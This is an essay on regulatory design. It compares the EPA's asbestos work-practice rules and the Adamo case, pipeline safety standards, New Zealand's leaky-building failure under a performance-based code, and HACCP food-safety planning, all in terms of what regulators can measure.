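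A power station's owner knows there is a monitor in the stack but cannot use that knowledge to cheat, because the monitor never stops. Regulators cannot easily fit such a monitor to every car, so they need surprise tests instead. If the car's software cannot distinguish a test from an ordinary journey, the car has to be clean on both. Surprise tests and continuous monitoring both find pollution only after it has entered the air. That is tolerable for exhaust, where a few dirty journeys do little harm before the regulator orders a recall, but much less so where a single bad result would be a disaster.

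## Asbestos demolition and pipelines: known means where outcomes cannot be measured

The sulphur programme could rely on monitors because a power station's gas leaves through a stack. When a wrecking crew pulls down a building insulated with asbestos, fibres escape wherever the material breaks, and no instrument can record the total. American regulators therefore require the crew to remove the asbestos first and keep it wet, a method they know reduces the dust. This design standard works better than a limit on emissions that nobody could measure. By the same reasoning, the Clean Air Act now lets the EPA prescribe a method for controlling a hazardous pollutant only where an emissions limit is not feasible. Pipeline regulators also match rules to what they can know and measure, but separately for each part of the hazard.

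### Why a demolition site has no meter

Builders used asbestos, a fibrous mineral, to insulate boilers and pipes and to fireproof steel beams. Breathing in the fibres can cause cancer. In a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), Justice Stevens noted that even low or intermittent exposure can cause cancer 20 or 30 years later. He cited a woman who died of a cancer found almost exclusively in asbestos workers. Her only contact with asbestos was washing the clothes her children wore to work at an asbestos company.

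Regulators cannot wait 30 years to see who falls ill from asbestos, so they have to control the fibres. The rate of emission from a plant's stack is the concentration of the pollutant multiplied by the flow of gas. If 200 cubic metres of gas pass the monitor each second and each cubic metre contains 2 grams of sulphur dioxide, the plant emits 400 grams a second. A demolition site has no single opening through which all the air passes, so there is no flow to multiply by. A sampler beside the site can count the fibres in the air there, but a change in the wind could halve the count even if the crew released just as many.

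Air samples are still useful for protecting the crew, because a worker's exposure depends on the air around them, which a sampler can measure. Federal workplace rules limit the asbestos that workers may breathe, and an official interpretation, *Application of the asbestos standard to demolition of buildings with ACM* (2013), confirms that these limits and the related monitoring apply at demolition sites. Exposure in the surrounding streets depends on everything that leaves the site, so the measurement condition can fail for the neighbours even when it holds for the crew.

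The EPA first tried to use visible emissions as a proxy, since checking for them needed no instrument. In 1971 it proposed to ban visible emissions of asbestos from the repair or demolition of any building except a single-family house. Firms objected that they could hardly do such work without making some visible dust, and the agency accepted that the ban would stop many repairs and demolitions. The proxy was also too lenient, because air that looks clean can still carry dangerous fibres. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Amendments to Asbestos Standard* (1984) records that a member of the public made this objection to the visible-emission limits that remained elsewhere in the asbestos rules.

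Visible leaks can be a workable proxy in other industries. Coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, leak through many doors and lids. For some ovens, Congress set limits that an observer can check by counting, such as 3% of doors leaking and 16 seconds of visible emissions each time workers load an oven. Demolition is different because a wrecking crew can't knock down a wall without raising dust, while an oven operator can repair a leaking door and keep working.

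### Wetting and removal before demolition

In 1973 the EPA replaced its proposed ban with instructions for demolition crews. Before wrecking a building's load-bearing structure, crews had to wet and remove the crumbly asbestos on its boilers, pipes and load-bearing parts. They also had to keep the debris wet throughout the job. Water holds the fibres together, and early removal keeps the asbestos away from the machines that would crush it.

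The current federal rule, eCFR's *Standard for demolition and renovation*, requires the owner or contractor to inspect the building for asbestos before work starts. The full procedure applies to a demolition if the building contains at least 260 feet of regulated asbestos on pipes, 160 square feet on other parts or 35 cubic feet that has already come loose. The owner or contractor must normally notify the government 10 working days ahead. They must then wet the asbestos, remove it before doing anything that would break it up, and lower it to the ground without dropping it. Asbestos that the crew strips off more than 50 feet up must come down in leak-tight chutes or containers. Someone trained in the rules must be on site.

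An inspector can check most of this by looking. The hardest part to judge is whether the material is "adequately wet". Under the EPA's regulatory definition, visible dust coming from the asbestos proves that it is too dry, but the absence of visible dust does not prove that it is wet enough.

Enforcement also focuses on conduct. Michigan's environmental regulator accused a company of breaches at buildings in four cities, including failing to remove asbestos, contain it properly, and wet it adequately during and after stripping (MDEQ, 2013). The regulator can prove these charges without showing how many fibres escaped.

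The rules also cover cases where the usual method does not work. Below 0 °C, a crew may strip asbestos without wetting it, but must remove the parts with asbestos whole or in sections as far as possible and record the temperature three times a day. If a public authority orders the demolition of a building that is about to collapse, the crew need not remove the asbestos first, but must wet the part of the building that contains it during demolition.

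These exceptions depend on knowing why wetting works and when it cannot be done safely, but they may weaken protection. The same member of the public told the EPA that asbestos should not be removed in weather too cold for wetting, because wetting can cut dust levels tenfold. The EPA left the question to a wider review, and the freezing-weather exception is still in force.

### The Adamo case

The wetting rule led to a dispute over whether a design standard could count as an "emission standard". The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to set emission standards for hazardous pollutants and made it a crime to knowingly violate them. A first offender faced a fine of up to $25,000 a day, a year in prison or both. Prosecutors charged the Adamo Wrecking Company with failing to follow the asbestos procedures while demolishing a building in Detroit. According to Stevens, the EPA had told the company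 directly about the wetting rule, and the company had promised to obey it on future jobs, including the one that led to the charge.

Adamo argued that it had not broken an emission standard. Its lawyer, Stanley Lipnick, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the EPA had issued a work-practice regulation and simply "gave it the title" of emission standard.

In January 1978 the Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion noted that the Act required the EPA to set each standard "at the level" that would protect public health with an ample margin of safety, and dealt separately with the techniques and controls for reaching that level. The majority concluded that an emission standard had to be a quantitative limit, and that the EPA could not turn a work practice into one by renaming it. The severity of the penalties also counted against the government, because courts resolve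 doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the defendant.

Three of the four dissenters objected mainly that the Act did not allow a trial court to review the rule at all. Stevens, the fourth, noted that public hearings had shown that demolition always releases some asbestos and that nobody can measure how much. If Congress had ordered the EPA to regulate asbestos using only numerical standards, he wrote, it had "commanded an impossible task". The agency would have had to choose between closing down an industry and leaving a deadly pollutant uncontrolled.

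The majority was right that a wetting rule doesn't set an emissions limit, but as Stevens pointed out, the EPA had no practical way to enforce one. The agency needed explicit power to prescribe methods.

Congress had already amended the law in August 1977, five months before the ruling, to allow a "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standard" where an emission standard was not feasible. Several wrecking companies in Illinois had defeated similar charges in late 1974 and early 1975, and the EPA had asked Congress to confirm its authority. In its report, a Senate committee nevertheless stated a "strong preference for numerical emission limitations" and expected the new power to apply in very few cases. The amendment could not save the prosecution of Adamo, which rested on the older text. The majority used the amendment against the government, as evidence that Congress considered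 work practices and emission standards different things.

Stevens warned that the amended Act still had a gap, because it let the EPA issue work-practice rules but prohibited only violations of emission standards. The present Act forbids operating in violation of any "emissions standard, limitation or regulation" made under the section. The EPA reissued many of its asbestos work practices in June 1978 and the rest in April 1984. The last group included the requirement to keep asbestos wet between removal and disposal, so a mistaken label had put an important part of the rule in doubt for six years.

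### The feasibility test in section 112(h)

The power that Congress created in 1977 is now in section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act. The EPA must use a numerical limit whenever it is feasible to set and enforce one. If the head of the agency judges that it is not feasible, the EPA may instead require a particular design, type of equipment, work practice or way of operating, or a combination of these.

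The section defines "not feasible" by two alternative tests:

- The pollutant cannot pass through "a conveyance designed and constructed to emit or capture" it, or requiring or using such a conveyance would conflict with another law.
- Measuring emissions from that class of sources "is not practicable due to technological and economic limitations".

A conveyance here means something like a stack or duct. Asbestos from a demolition meets the first test because the crew cannot channel it through one. A pollutant that leaves through a stack could still meet the second test if no instrument could measure it accurately or the instrument would cost too much for that type of plant.

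These tests write the measurement condition into law. The first covers pollution that has no single point at which to measure it, and the reference to technological and economic limits corresponds to measuring accurately and at acceptable cost. But the statute addresses only whether emissions can be measured. It doesn't address whether they are a good proxy for harm, which was the problem with counting every ton of sulphur dioxide equally.

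Section 112 is less explicit about the means condition. The EPA must judge that a work practice is consistent with the parts of the section that determine how strict its standards should be. To make that judgment, the EPA needs to know something about what the practice achieves, but the section sets no separate test for how good that knowledge must be. If the EPA could neither measure a pollutant nor control it, the conditions for replacing a numerical limit would be met, but the agency would have no effective method to prescribe.

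When the EPA requires a design or a device, Section 112(h) also makes it add requirements to ensure proper operation and maintenance, since a filter does little good if nobody replaces it when it clogs.

### Proving that another method works as well

A firm may know a better method than the one in the rule. Section 112(h) requires the EPA to permit an alternative if the firm proves to the agency's satisfaction, after public notice and a chance to comment, that the alternative will reduce emissions at least as much. This gives firms some of the freedom they would have under an outcome standard, but they have to supply the evidence.

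The clause requires the firm to compare emissions, even though the EPA prescribes a method only when it cannot feasibly limit emissions. Comparing two methods can be much easier than measuring the total emissions from every site. Suppose a contractor strips two identical lengths of insulated pipe in a sealed room, one with water and one with a new tool. If the air afterwards contains 8 fibres per litre in the first case and 5 in the second, the new tool did better in that test. The contractor doesn't need to know how much asbestos escapes from any real building, and the EPA could rely on the same experiment for many jobs.

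The result from the sealed room must also hold at the building site. Diesel engines that performed well in a laboratory often did worse on the road, and a tool that works when an expert uses it on a straight pipe may fail on awkward joints or with a tired crew. Whoever judges equivalence must know which differences between the test and real work matter, so an equivalence clause also depends on the means condition.

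The asbestos rules have a narrower clause. According to the eCFR, a contractor renovating a building may apply to skip wetting the asbestos where water would unavoidably damage equipment or create a safety hazard. The contractor must then use exhaust ventilation, sealed glove bags or leak-tight wrapping. If none of these is usable, the contractor may propose another method, which needs written approval based on a finding that the method controls emissions equally well. The contractor must keep the approval at the worksite, so an inspector can check the crew's work against it.

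Equivalence clauses can create a lot of work for regulators. The National Academies committee warned that a large industry may send a regulator many requests, each of which it must assess. The clauses can also slow inspections. American offshore inspectors use a standard checklist to make more than 20,000 inspections a year, often at several facilities in a day. They would need other techniques if every facility used a different approved method.

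### Pipelines: one hazard, three kinds of rule

Both conditions can hold for one cause of an accident but not for another. Pipeline regulators use more than one type of rule to prevent leaks and ruptures. The National Academies committee described how they deal with three causes of failure.

| Cause of failure | What the regulator knows or can measure | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **External corrosion** | A proven remedy works under a wide range of conditions | Install cathodic protection | Design standard |
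| **Excessive pressure** | Pressure is measurable, and a formula gives a safe maximum | Stay below the calculated limit | Outcome standard |
| **Damage from digging** | A notification system helps everywhere, but other risks depend on the place | Join the notification system, and write and run a damage-prevention programme | Design standard and management-based rule |

Cathodic protection generally means applying a low-voltage electric current to the pipe, which slows the chemical reaction that corrodes steel. Regulators in the United States and Canada require it. They lose little by prescribing it because they understand this kind of corrosion well and the same remedy suits nearly every steel pipeline.

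The risk from pressure depends on several design choices that can be traded against one another. By a standard engineering formula, a pipe's wall begins to yield at a pressure of *P* = 2*St*/*D*, where *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* is the thickness of the wall and *D* is the pipe's diameter. A pipe 20 inches across, with a quarter-inch wall and steel that yields at 52,000 pounds per square inch (psi), begins to yield at 1,300 psi. Either a wall 25% thicker or steel 25% stronger would raise this to 1,625 psi. Regulators set the permitted pressure lower to leave a margin. An operator that wants to move more gas can choose whichever improvement is cheaper, while the regulator checks the pressure.

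Damage from digging is harder to control because the people who cause it usually don't work for the pipeline's operator. American operators must take part in "call-before-you-dig" systems, which let anyone planning to dig find out what is buried there. The committee called these systems a proven way to reduce damage. But the risks also depend on where the pipe runs. Ploughs can hit a pipe under farmland, and builders can hit one beside a housing estate, where a rupture could kill many more people. The regulator therefore also requires each operator to plan for its own route, for example by adding protective casings, patrolling the line or informing local residents.

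Dividing the hazard lets the regulator use what it knows about each part, but the parts are not always independent. Suppose the regulator allows 900 psi in the quarter-inch pipe. If corrosion thins the wall to 0.15 inches, the formula gives a yield pressure of only 780 psi. The pipe could then fail at a legal pressure, so the pressure limit is a good proxy for safety only while the corrosion rule works.

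The committee observed that catastrophes on offshore oil platforms arise from many interacting factors, and that measures that reduce ordinary worker injuries may do little to prevent them. Detailed rules for each component cannot fully address such a hazard. This limit also matters for proposals to divide an AI system's plan into parts that people can check.

The pipeline examples illustrate how regulators match rules to problems, but they don't establish how much safety the combination provides. The National Academies committee did not intend its case studies to assess how well the regimes worked.

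### An unknown level of safety

A rule can prescribe a sensible method without anyone knowing how safe the result is, so compliance can hide an unknown amount of danger. The EPA's asbestos rule is open to this objection. In 1973 the agency decided that an ample margin of safety did not require it to prohibit all asbestos emissions, but it could not measure how much asbestos would escape from a demolition that followed its rule.

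The problem remains even if the method works equally well everywhere. Suppose wetting prevents 90% of the release, in line with the tenfold dust reduction claimed by the member of the public. A building that would have released 10 units of fibre then releases 1, and a building that would have released 1,000 releases 100. Both crews have obeyed the rule, but the second crew exposes its neighbours to a hundred times as much asbestos. The required method determines roughly what proportion of the fibre escapes, but the neighbours' risk depends on the total amount.

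The EPA could reduce this uncertainty by studying a sample of demolitions closely, or by testing wetting in a sealed space, and then estimate how much escapes from buildings of different sizes. That would cost far less than measuring emissions at every site. Regulators who set design standards still need to measure how well a method works, or else they are relying on its reputation, but they can do most of that measurement in advance.

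The fig-leaf objection is strongest where an outcome standard is available. At a demolition site, no inspector could have checked whether crews met an emission limit. The proposed ban on visible dust was enforceable, but it would have prevented much necessary work and still missed the invisible fibres. The wetting rule at least makes crews do something that reduces the danger, even if nobody knows exactly by how much.

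### When the prescribed method goes out of date

Even when regulators know a method is safe, a better one may appear later. A 1970 Senate report expressed concern that too many prescriptive rules would discourage firms from looking for "the most economic, acceptable technique". The National Academies committee added that the regulator must notice a change in technology before it can amend the rule.

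Regulators sometimes refer to an industry standard that engineers update regularly, instead of writing the technical details themselves. In the United States this helps less than it might, because the regulator usually has to amend its rule before a newer edition of the standard becomes binding.

Regulators can also require the immediate result that a device produces, instead of the device itself. Offshore drillers line a well with steel casing and pump cement around it, and they need to keep the casing centred so that the cement can seal it. Industry standards recommend bow-type centralisers for this. In its 2016 rule on well control, the American offshore regulator required adequate centring but did not insist on those devices, because new ways to centre the casing were appearing. This approach works when someone can verify the immediate result. At a demolition site, the result that matters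 is fewer fibres in the air, which regulators cannot measure.

An equivalence clause lets firms use a better method without a new rule, but the first firm to do so has to pay to prove that it works at least as well as the required one. Under section 112(h), the EPA's permission covers the source that applied, so a competitor may have to submit its own proof. A small demolition contractor has little reason to pay for this research when wetting is already lawful and cheap.

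The core of the asbestos rule has changed little since 1973. Water may still be the best method, or contractors may have had too little reason to look for a better one. It is hard to tell which, because nobody measures how much asbestos escapes from ordinary demolitions.

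## New Zealand's leaky buildings: approval before the outcome could be seen

The EPA told demolition crews how to handle asbestos because nobody could measure how much of it escaped. New Zealand had a similar difficulty with rain getting into houses, but in the early 1990s it replaced detailed building rules with a code that stated the results required. Walls had to keep out damaging water, but officials had no reliable way to tell from drawings whether a new type of wall would do so. They approved thousands of homes whose walls let water in and trapped it, and the timber inside rotted out of sight. The building regulator ordered an inquiry in 2002. The inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) concluded that no single group was wholly at fault.

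### From bylaws to a stated result

Before the Building Act 1991, New Zealand's building provisions were spread across more than 30 Acts administered by 19 government departments, and councils added bylaws that differed around the country. In an addendum to their report, Hunn and colleagues trace the reform to the industry's complaints in 1982 about the cost of these controls. A government commission later found that the prescriptive bylaws left builders little scope to use cheaper methods. The new building code came into force on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, it was meant to make the building sector more innovative and efficient.

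Clause E2 of the code, on external moisture, required roofs and outside walls to prevent the "penetration of water that could cause undue dampness, or damage to building elements". This was a sensible requirement, but Hunn and colleagues found no quantifiable criteria for deciding whether a wall met it, although most other parts of the code had them. It was as if the city in the earlier example had required living rooms to be suitably warm without specifying 18 °C. Even with a numerical limit, an official who had only drawings would have had to predict how wet the timber would be after several winters.

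### Approval on paper

The Act created a national regulator, the Building Industry Authority (BIA), which published ready-made designs and test methods. Councils had to accept any building that followed them. An owner who wanted to build differently could propose an "alternative solution", which the council could approve only if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the solution would meet the code. Owners could also pay a private certifier to check the plans and inspect the work, and councils had to accept the certifier's certificates.

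New claddings generally took the alternative route, because the published designs barely covered them. The test method for house walls was nine lines long, mostly referring to a weathertightness test in a joint Australian and New Zealand standard. That test seems to have played little part in approvals. Officials relied instead on appraisals, mainly from the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ). BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, and Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific testing for water penetration in any of them.

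Critics told the inquiry that appraisers relied heavily on suppliers' trade literature. Regulators depend on the regulated party in a similar way when banks calculate their own risks. The certificates were also conditional. A product would meet the code if people designed, installed and maintained it as the certificate specified, but the law did not require anyone to inspect the work at each site.

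The best time to inspect was just before the cladding went on, while the flashings (strips that direct water away from joints) were still visible. The inquiry found little evidence of such inspections and heard that market-rate fees would not cover them. Some councils also judged staff by how many consents they issued in the minimum time. Officials put more of their effort into checking structural strength because it had detailed criteria.

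### How the walls rotted

Monolithic cladding gives a house a flush, plaster-like surface, made from materials such as fibre-cement sheets or coated polystyrene. By 2002 builders were using it on about 41% of new homes. It suited a fashionable "Mediterranean" style with complicated roofs, enclosed balconies and often no eaves. These houses had more joints where rain could enter, and less shelter over them.

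The rigid panels sat on a flexible timber frame. As the timber dried out, and as wind, heat and earthquakes moved the building, the panels and frame shifted by different amounts and the joints opened. Rain came in through the joints and around windows, where builders had often fitted flashings badly or left them out. Most owners didn't know that the sealants needed inspection at least once a year.

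Older walls also leaked, but they had a backup that let water drain away and the frame dry out. A drained cavity, which is a gap between the cladding and the frame, allows this. Many of the new walls relied on the outer skin alone, so water that got past it stayed against the timber. BRANZ later measured drying times inside walls in hours per gram of water. If 10 grams reach the frame, the timber dries in 10 hours at one hour per gram, but takes about six weeks at 100 hours per gram, and it will probably rain again before then.

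Fungi grew quickly in the wet timber because builders now generally used untreated kiln-dried framing. The inquiry found frames with large portions rotted out within two years of construction. Other walls took longer to fail, and a house could look sound from outside while its balcony was close to collapse.

Prevention would have been cheap. Builders told the inquiry that drainage and proper flashings added little to the cost of a new home.

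### Estimates of hidden damage

Nobody could count the rotten walls without opening some of them, and few people wanted to do that because owners feared for the value of their homes and builders feared liability. Many disputes ended in confidential settlements, which kept evidence about failed walls from everyone else. One private survey firm had found unacceptable leaks in about 60% of 287 homes that it had inspected for prospective buyers, but some people doubted that these homes were representative.

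In August 2002, Hunn and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of repairs, for apartments only. They estimated that builders put monolithic cladding on 1,200 to 2,400 new apartments a year. If half needed repairs at NZ$20,000 each, the work would cost NZ$12–24 million a year, or NZ$120–240 million over a decade. Media reports at the time suggested more than NZ$1 billion, while some in the industry thought even the inquiry's figure was too high.

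Later estimates were far larger. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites reports that up to 18,000 homes and many multi-unit buildings were affected. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) repeats PricewaterhouseCoopers' estimate of the financial liability, NZ$11.3 billion. By 2010 that was the lowest estimate, equal to about 6% of a year's national output. The highest was NZ$33 billion, assuming 110,000 homes would cost an average of NZ$300,000 each to repair or replace.

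These totals cover different sets of buildings, so their growth doesn't measure how fast the rot spread. Much of the growth comes from the assumed repair cost, which is fifteen times higher in the largest estimate than in the inquiry's. Nearly twenty years after the code came into force, the scale of the failure was still uncertain by a factor of three.

### Approvals during the delay

If councils approve *n* homes a year with a hidden defect, the damage takes *d* years to show, and the authorities take another *r* years to respond, builders will put up *n*(*d* + *r*) defective homes before anything changes. In New Zealand, *r* was probably the larger part of the delay. May dates the first symptoms to the mid-1990s, but the BIA didn't tell its minister about them until 30 April 2002, according to *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* on the news site Scoop. At the rate of building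 given by the inquiry, six years of delay meant another 7,200 to 14,400 apartments with monolithic cladding, though not all of them leaked.

The BIA's chairman apologised. The minister accepted his view that any earlier information would have been anecdotal, but had still wanted the warning. Firm evidence was hard to get because it meant cutting into people's walls, and approvals continued in the meantime.

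Measuring an outcome late can still protect people if builders expect to pay for any defects found. In New Zealand they often had little reason to expect that. The Act barred civil claims more than ten years after the work, and some developers liquidated their companies as soon as a project was complete. The inquiry met many owners who could not resolve their claims for this reason. Several large Auckland builders later went into receivership because of repair costs. When inspectors found wet timber, they could warn future buyers, but existing owners had already paid for the defective walls. The outcome therefore has to be measurable before many buildings are approved, or at least while the responsible firm still exists and can pay.

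### May's argument about accountability

Peter May, a political scientist, argues that New Zealand gave builders flexibility without making anyone accountable enough for results. An inspector can hold a builder to a prescriptive rule, but an outcome standard requires someone to hold the builder to the outcome. Neither councils nor private certifiers could judge how an unfamiliar cladding would perform, and the BIA gave them little guidance.

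Competition made this worse. Developers could choose which council's area to build in, and whether to use the council or a private certifier. A strict council risked losing development to a more lenient one. May describes the result as a race to the bottom in approval standards, especially for alternative designs.

He does not blame outcome standards as such. He accepts that New Zealand's old bylaws might not have prevented the leaks, because similar claddings leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. But he thinks that under the old bylaws the authorities would very likely have dealt with the problem before it became a crisis.

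Evidence from Vancouver gives that claim only limited support. The city imposed a moratorium on most of the coated-polystyrene systems in January 1996, three years after revised guidelines had failed to solve the problem. Hunn and colleagues reported that more than half of the 800 apartment complexes built there between 1980 and 1995 leaked. The authorities acted sooner than New Zealand's did, but only after most of the damage had been done. Prescriptive rules give little early warning if they permit a method that nobody has tested in the local climate.

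May is more persuasive about why accountability failed. He attributes the failure less to feasibility than to a government that wanted a smaller state and lighter enforcement, and did not want to invest the necessary resources. The unused laboratory test and the missing inspections fit this view. But spending more would not have answered every question, because New Zealand had done little research on how walls handle water. In a later article, *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), May also finds accountability shortfalls in fire, food and nuclear safety, and warns that they could let industries gain subtle influence over their regulators.

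### Timber, workmanship and certifiers

Some people put more of the blame on the rules that had come to allow untreated framing. That change cannot explain why walls leaked, but it helps explain why leaks did so much damage. Suppose 20 of every 100 homes leak. If treated frames rot in one leaking home out of ten, two homes are damaged. If untreated frames rot in six out of ten, twelve are. Requiring treated timber is a design standard, and it had protected houses against leaks that nobody measured. Hunn and colleagues warned more generally about combining several minimum standards. Untreated timber may be adequate in a dry wall, and a sealed skin may be adequate over a frame that tolerates damp, but together they leave no margin for error.

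Poor workmanship also contributed. A large site might have more than 50 subcontractors, many supplying only labour, and often nobody took responsibility for how one trade's work fitted with the next. Companies that built many houses from standard designs and well-tried details generally did not have the same leaks. They worked under the same code, so a vaguely worded outcome standard was not enough to cause the failure by itself. The comparison is imperfect because their designs also tended to be more conservative. But it suggests that the code worked tolerably where builders already knew which methods were safe, and badly where they were experimenting.

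May thought the private certifiers were poorly trained. The inquiry saw little difference between certifiers and councils, and did not consider either group a fundamental cause. Better training would have helped certifiers question a drawing that showed no flashings, but they would still have lacked a criterion for judging the wall as a whole.

George Hawkins, the minister responsible, defended the code by saying that no building constructed in compliance with it had yet been found to leak (Scoop, *Building report 'sobering' says Minister*, 2002). This is close to true by definition, since a wall that lets in damaging water breaks clause E2. By adding that the trouble lay more in determining when buildings complied, he conceded that the measurement condition had failed.

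*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* argues instead that the reformers underestimated uncertainty about how a new system would turn out, as distinct from risk, which people can assess. Insurance and lawsuits could not identify and price the main causes of failure. Local authorities also approved buildings separately and had weak ways of passing back what they learned, so councils learned little from each other's bad experiences.

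### Tighter rules and new liability

Hunn and colleagues found insufficient evidence that the performance-based approach was to blame, and almost nobody in the industry wanted the old bylaws back. Hunn and colleagues recommended keeping the code but making the documents beneath it more prescriptive. They also recommended that, for the time being, the ready-made designs exclude face-sealed cladding, which relies on its outer skin to keep water out, in high-risk areas. Parliament replaced the regime in 2004. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the reforms, describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative.

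Research also began to show how to keep buildings weathertight. BRANZ built a test hut, measured the airflow behind claddings and worked out where cavities help. Some new homes still leak, however, and participants in BRANZ's *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction* attributed this to a failure of the industry as a system.

The government has recently tried to make building faster and cheaper. It has removed the consent requirement for granny flats, made it easier to use building products certified overseas, and in 2025 set targets for how soon inspections take place. The New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026) to builders reports that authorities completed 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days in the June quarter of 2026. Waiting time is easy to measure and matters to builders, but it doesn't show whether inspectors notice defects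 such as a missing flashing.

A larger proposed change concerns who pays for defects. New Zealand courts allow owners to sue councils for negligent building control, and each party responsible for a loss may have to pay all of it. If a builder, an architect and a council are equally to blame for a NZ$300,000 repair and the builder is insolvent, the owner can recover the full amount from the council. The Building Amendment Bill, which passed its first reading on 2 July 2026, would limit each party to its own share, so the owner would recover only NZ$200,000. Fee Langstone's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026) still describes the change as a proposal, and Mondaq's *Four Reforms Reshaping The New Zealand Property Law Landscape* (2026) reports that more than 60 bills were in progress when Parliament rose for that year's election.

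The government argues that councils have too often paid for defects they did not cause. To protect owners, its bill would require designers to carry professional indemnity insurance, and would require home warranties for most new homes and for major renovations costing NZ$100,000 or more (New Zealand Government, *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth*, 2026). An official quoted in interest.co.nz's *Mandatory home warranties* saw signs that new providers might enter the market.

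A warranty gives its provider a reason to check a wall before someone buys the house, if the provider knows what to look for. The provider must also be able to pay the claims. A fault in a popular cladding can damage thousands of homes at about the same time, and in Vancouver the builders' home warranty scheme collapsed.

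## Food-safety plans and offshore safety cases: rules about planning

New Zealand's councils could neither measure how wet a new wall would get nor tell builders which claddings were safe. Food regulators have a similar problem with bacteria. They cannot test enough meat or fish before people eat it, and food plants differ too much for one method to work for all of them. In the 1990s American regulators began to require food firms to find their own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it. Britain requires something similar of offshore oil platform operators, who must also get the regulator to accept the plan before they start work. These rules have probably reduced harm in some industries, but the people who check the plans have often failed to tell good plans from bad ones.

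### Bacteria that inspectors cannot see

For most of the twentieth century, American meat inspectors judged carcasses by sight, touch and smell. This "poke and sniff" method can detect visible dirt but not *Salmonella*.

Laboratory tests can detect contamination, but often too late. Coglianese and Lazer note that a plant must sometimes ship perishable food before the results come back. Contamination also varies within a lot, so a few clean samples are weak evidence that the rest of the lot is safe. If 1% of the packets in a lot contain bacteria, a laboratory that tests 60 of them has only about a 45% chance of finding a contaminated one.

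Judging a whole plant by its test results takes longer still. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) limits how often *Salmonella* may appear in samples from a plant. Inspectors take one sample each production day until they have a full set, which is 82 for steers and heifers, according to *Meat and Poultry* (2002), an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO). At five production days a week, that takes about 16 weeks, and people will have eaten much of the meat by then.

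Regulators could not prescribe one safe method either. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote its rule for fruit juice, it observed that no two processors use the same ingredients, technique and buildings, even for comparable products. Fish processors vary more because they handle over 350 species, and each product has its own dangers. The bacterium that causes botulism can grow in vacuum-packed fish, tuna can form toxic histamine, and shrimp can pick up bacteria after cooking. The people who run a plant usually know which of these could happen there, and they notice when a new machine or supplier changes the dangers.

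### How a food-safety plan works

The usual planning rule for food is *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP). The FDA applied it to seafood in 1997, and the USDA phased it in for meat and poultry between 1998 and 2000. GAO's *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001) lists its seven steps. The table applies them to an imaginary shrimp-cooking plant, with invented cooking figures.

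| Step | What the shrimp plant does |
|---|---|
| **Analyse the hazards** | Draws a flow chart of production and finds that *Listeria*, a bacterium that can kill, might survive cooking |
| **Identify critical control points** | Chooses the cooker, because the heat there can kill the bacteria |
| **Set critical limits** | Decides that every batch must stay at 90 °C or more for two minutes |
| **Monitor** | Records the time and temperature of each batch |
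| **Plan corrections** | Holds back any batch that falls short, cooks it again or destroys it, and fixes the cause |
| **Verify** | Calibrates the thermometer and sends occasional samples to a laboratory |
| **Keep records** | Files the plan, the readings and the corrections for inspectors to see |

Laboratory results take days, so the plan replaces the outcome with a proxy that the plant can measure immediately with a thermometer. The proxy is useful only if the limits on time and temperature are adequate, and the rule leaves the plant to find out whether two minutes at 90 °C kills *Listeria* in shrimp of that size in that cooker. In 1999, 40% of the plans that the FDA checked for cooked, ready-to-eat seafood lacked adequate limits.

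Regulators can add outcome standards to catch some of the plans that fail. For instance, the USDA allows *Salmonella* on no more than 1% of the steer carcasses it samples in a set, and it allows no visible faeces on any carcass.

Chemical plants have similar rules. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators required firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process and write procedures to prevent it. No laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, and serious accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of safety.

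### A model of the firm's choice

A firm that must write a plan may write a poor one, or write a good one and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan. Once it has a plan and knows what the plan would cost, it decides whether to carry it out. Four quantities affect these decisions:

- *C*p is the cost of planning.
- *M* is the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so at first it has only an expected value, *E*(*M*).
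- *P*1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- *P*2 is the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator will impose it. A firm with a plan will carry it out if *M* > −*P*2, that is, if any loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for not doing so. A firm will make a plan if *E*(*M*) − *C*p > −*P*1.

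Without penalties, a firm plans only when *E*(*M*) exceeds *C*p and carries out the plan only when *M* is positive. This gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Firms that join Europe's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| **B** | No | Yes | Planning | The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
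| **C** | Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | A firm looks for savings but finds a measure that benefits mainly the public |
| **D** | No | No | Both | HACCP |

The Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plan. The premise is that some firms would find ways to save money if they looked for them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

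Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. Food firms lose customers if people know their products cause illness, but investigators struggle to trace contamination to a particular plant. A careless plant therefore bears only some of the consequences of its carelessness.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Forcing firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing worth doing. The expected saving is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

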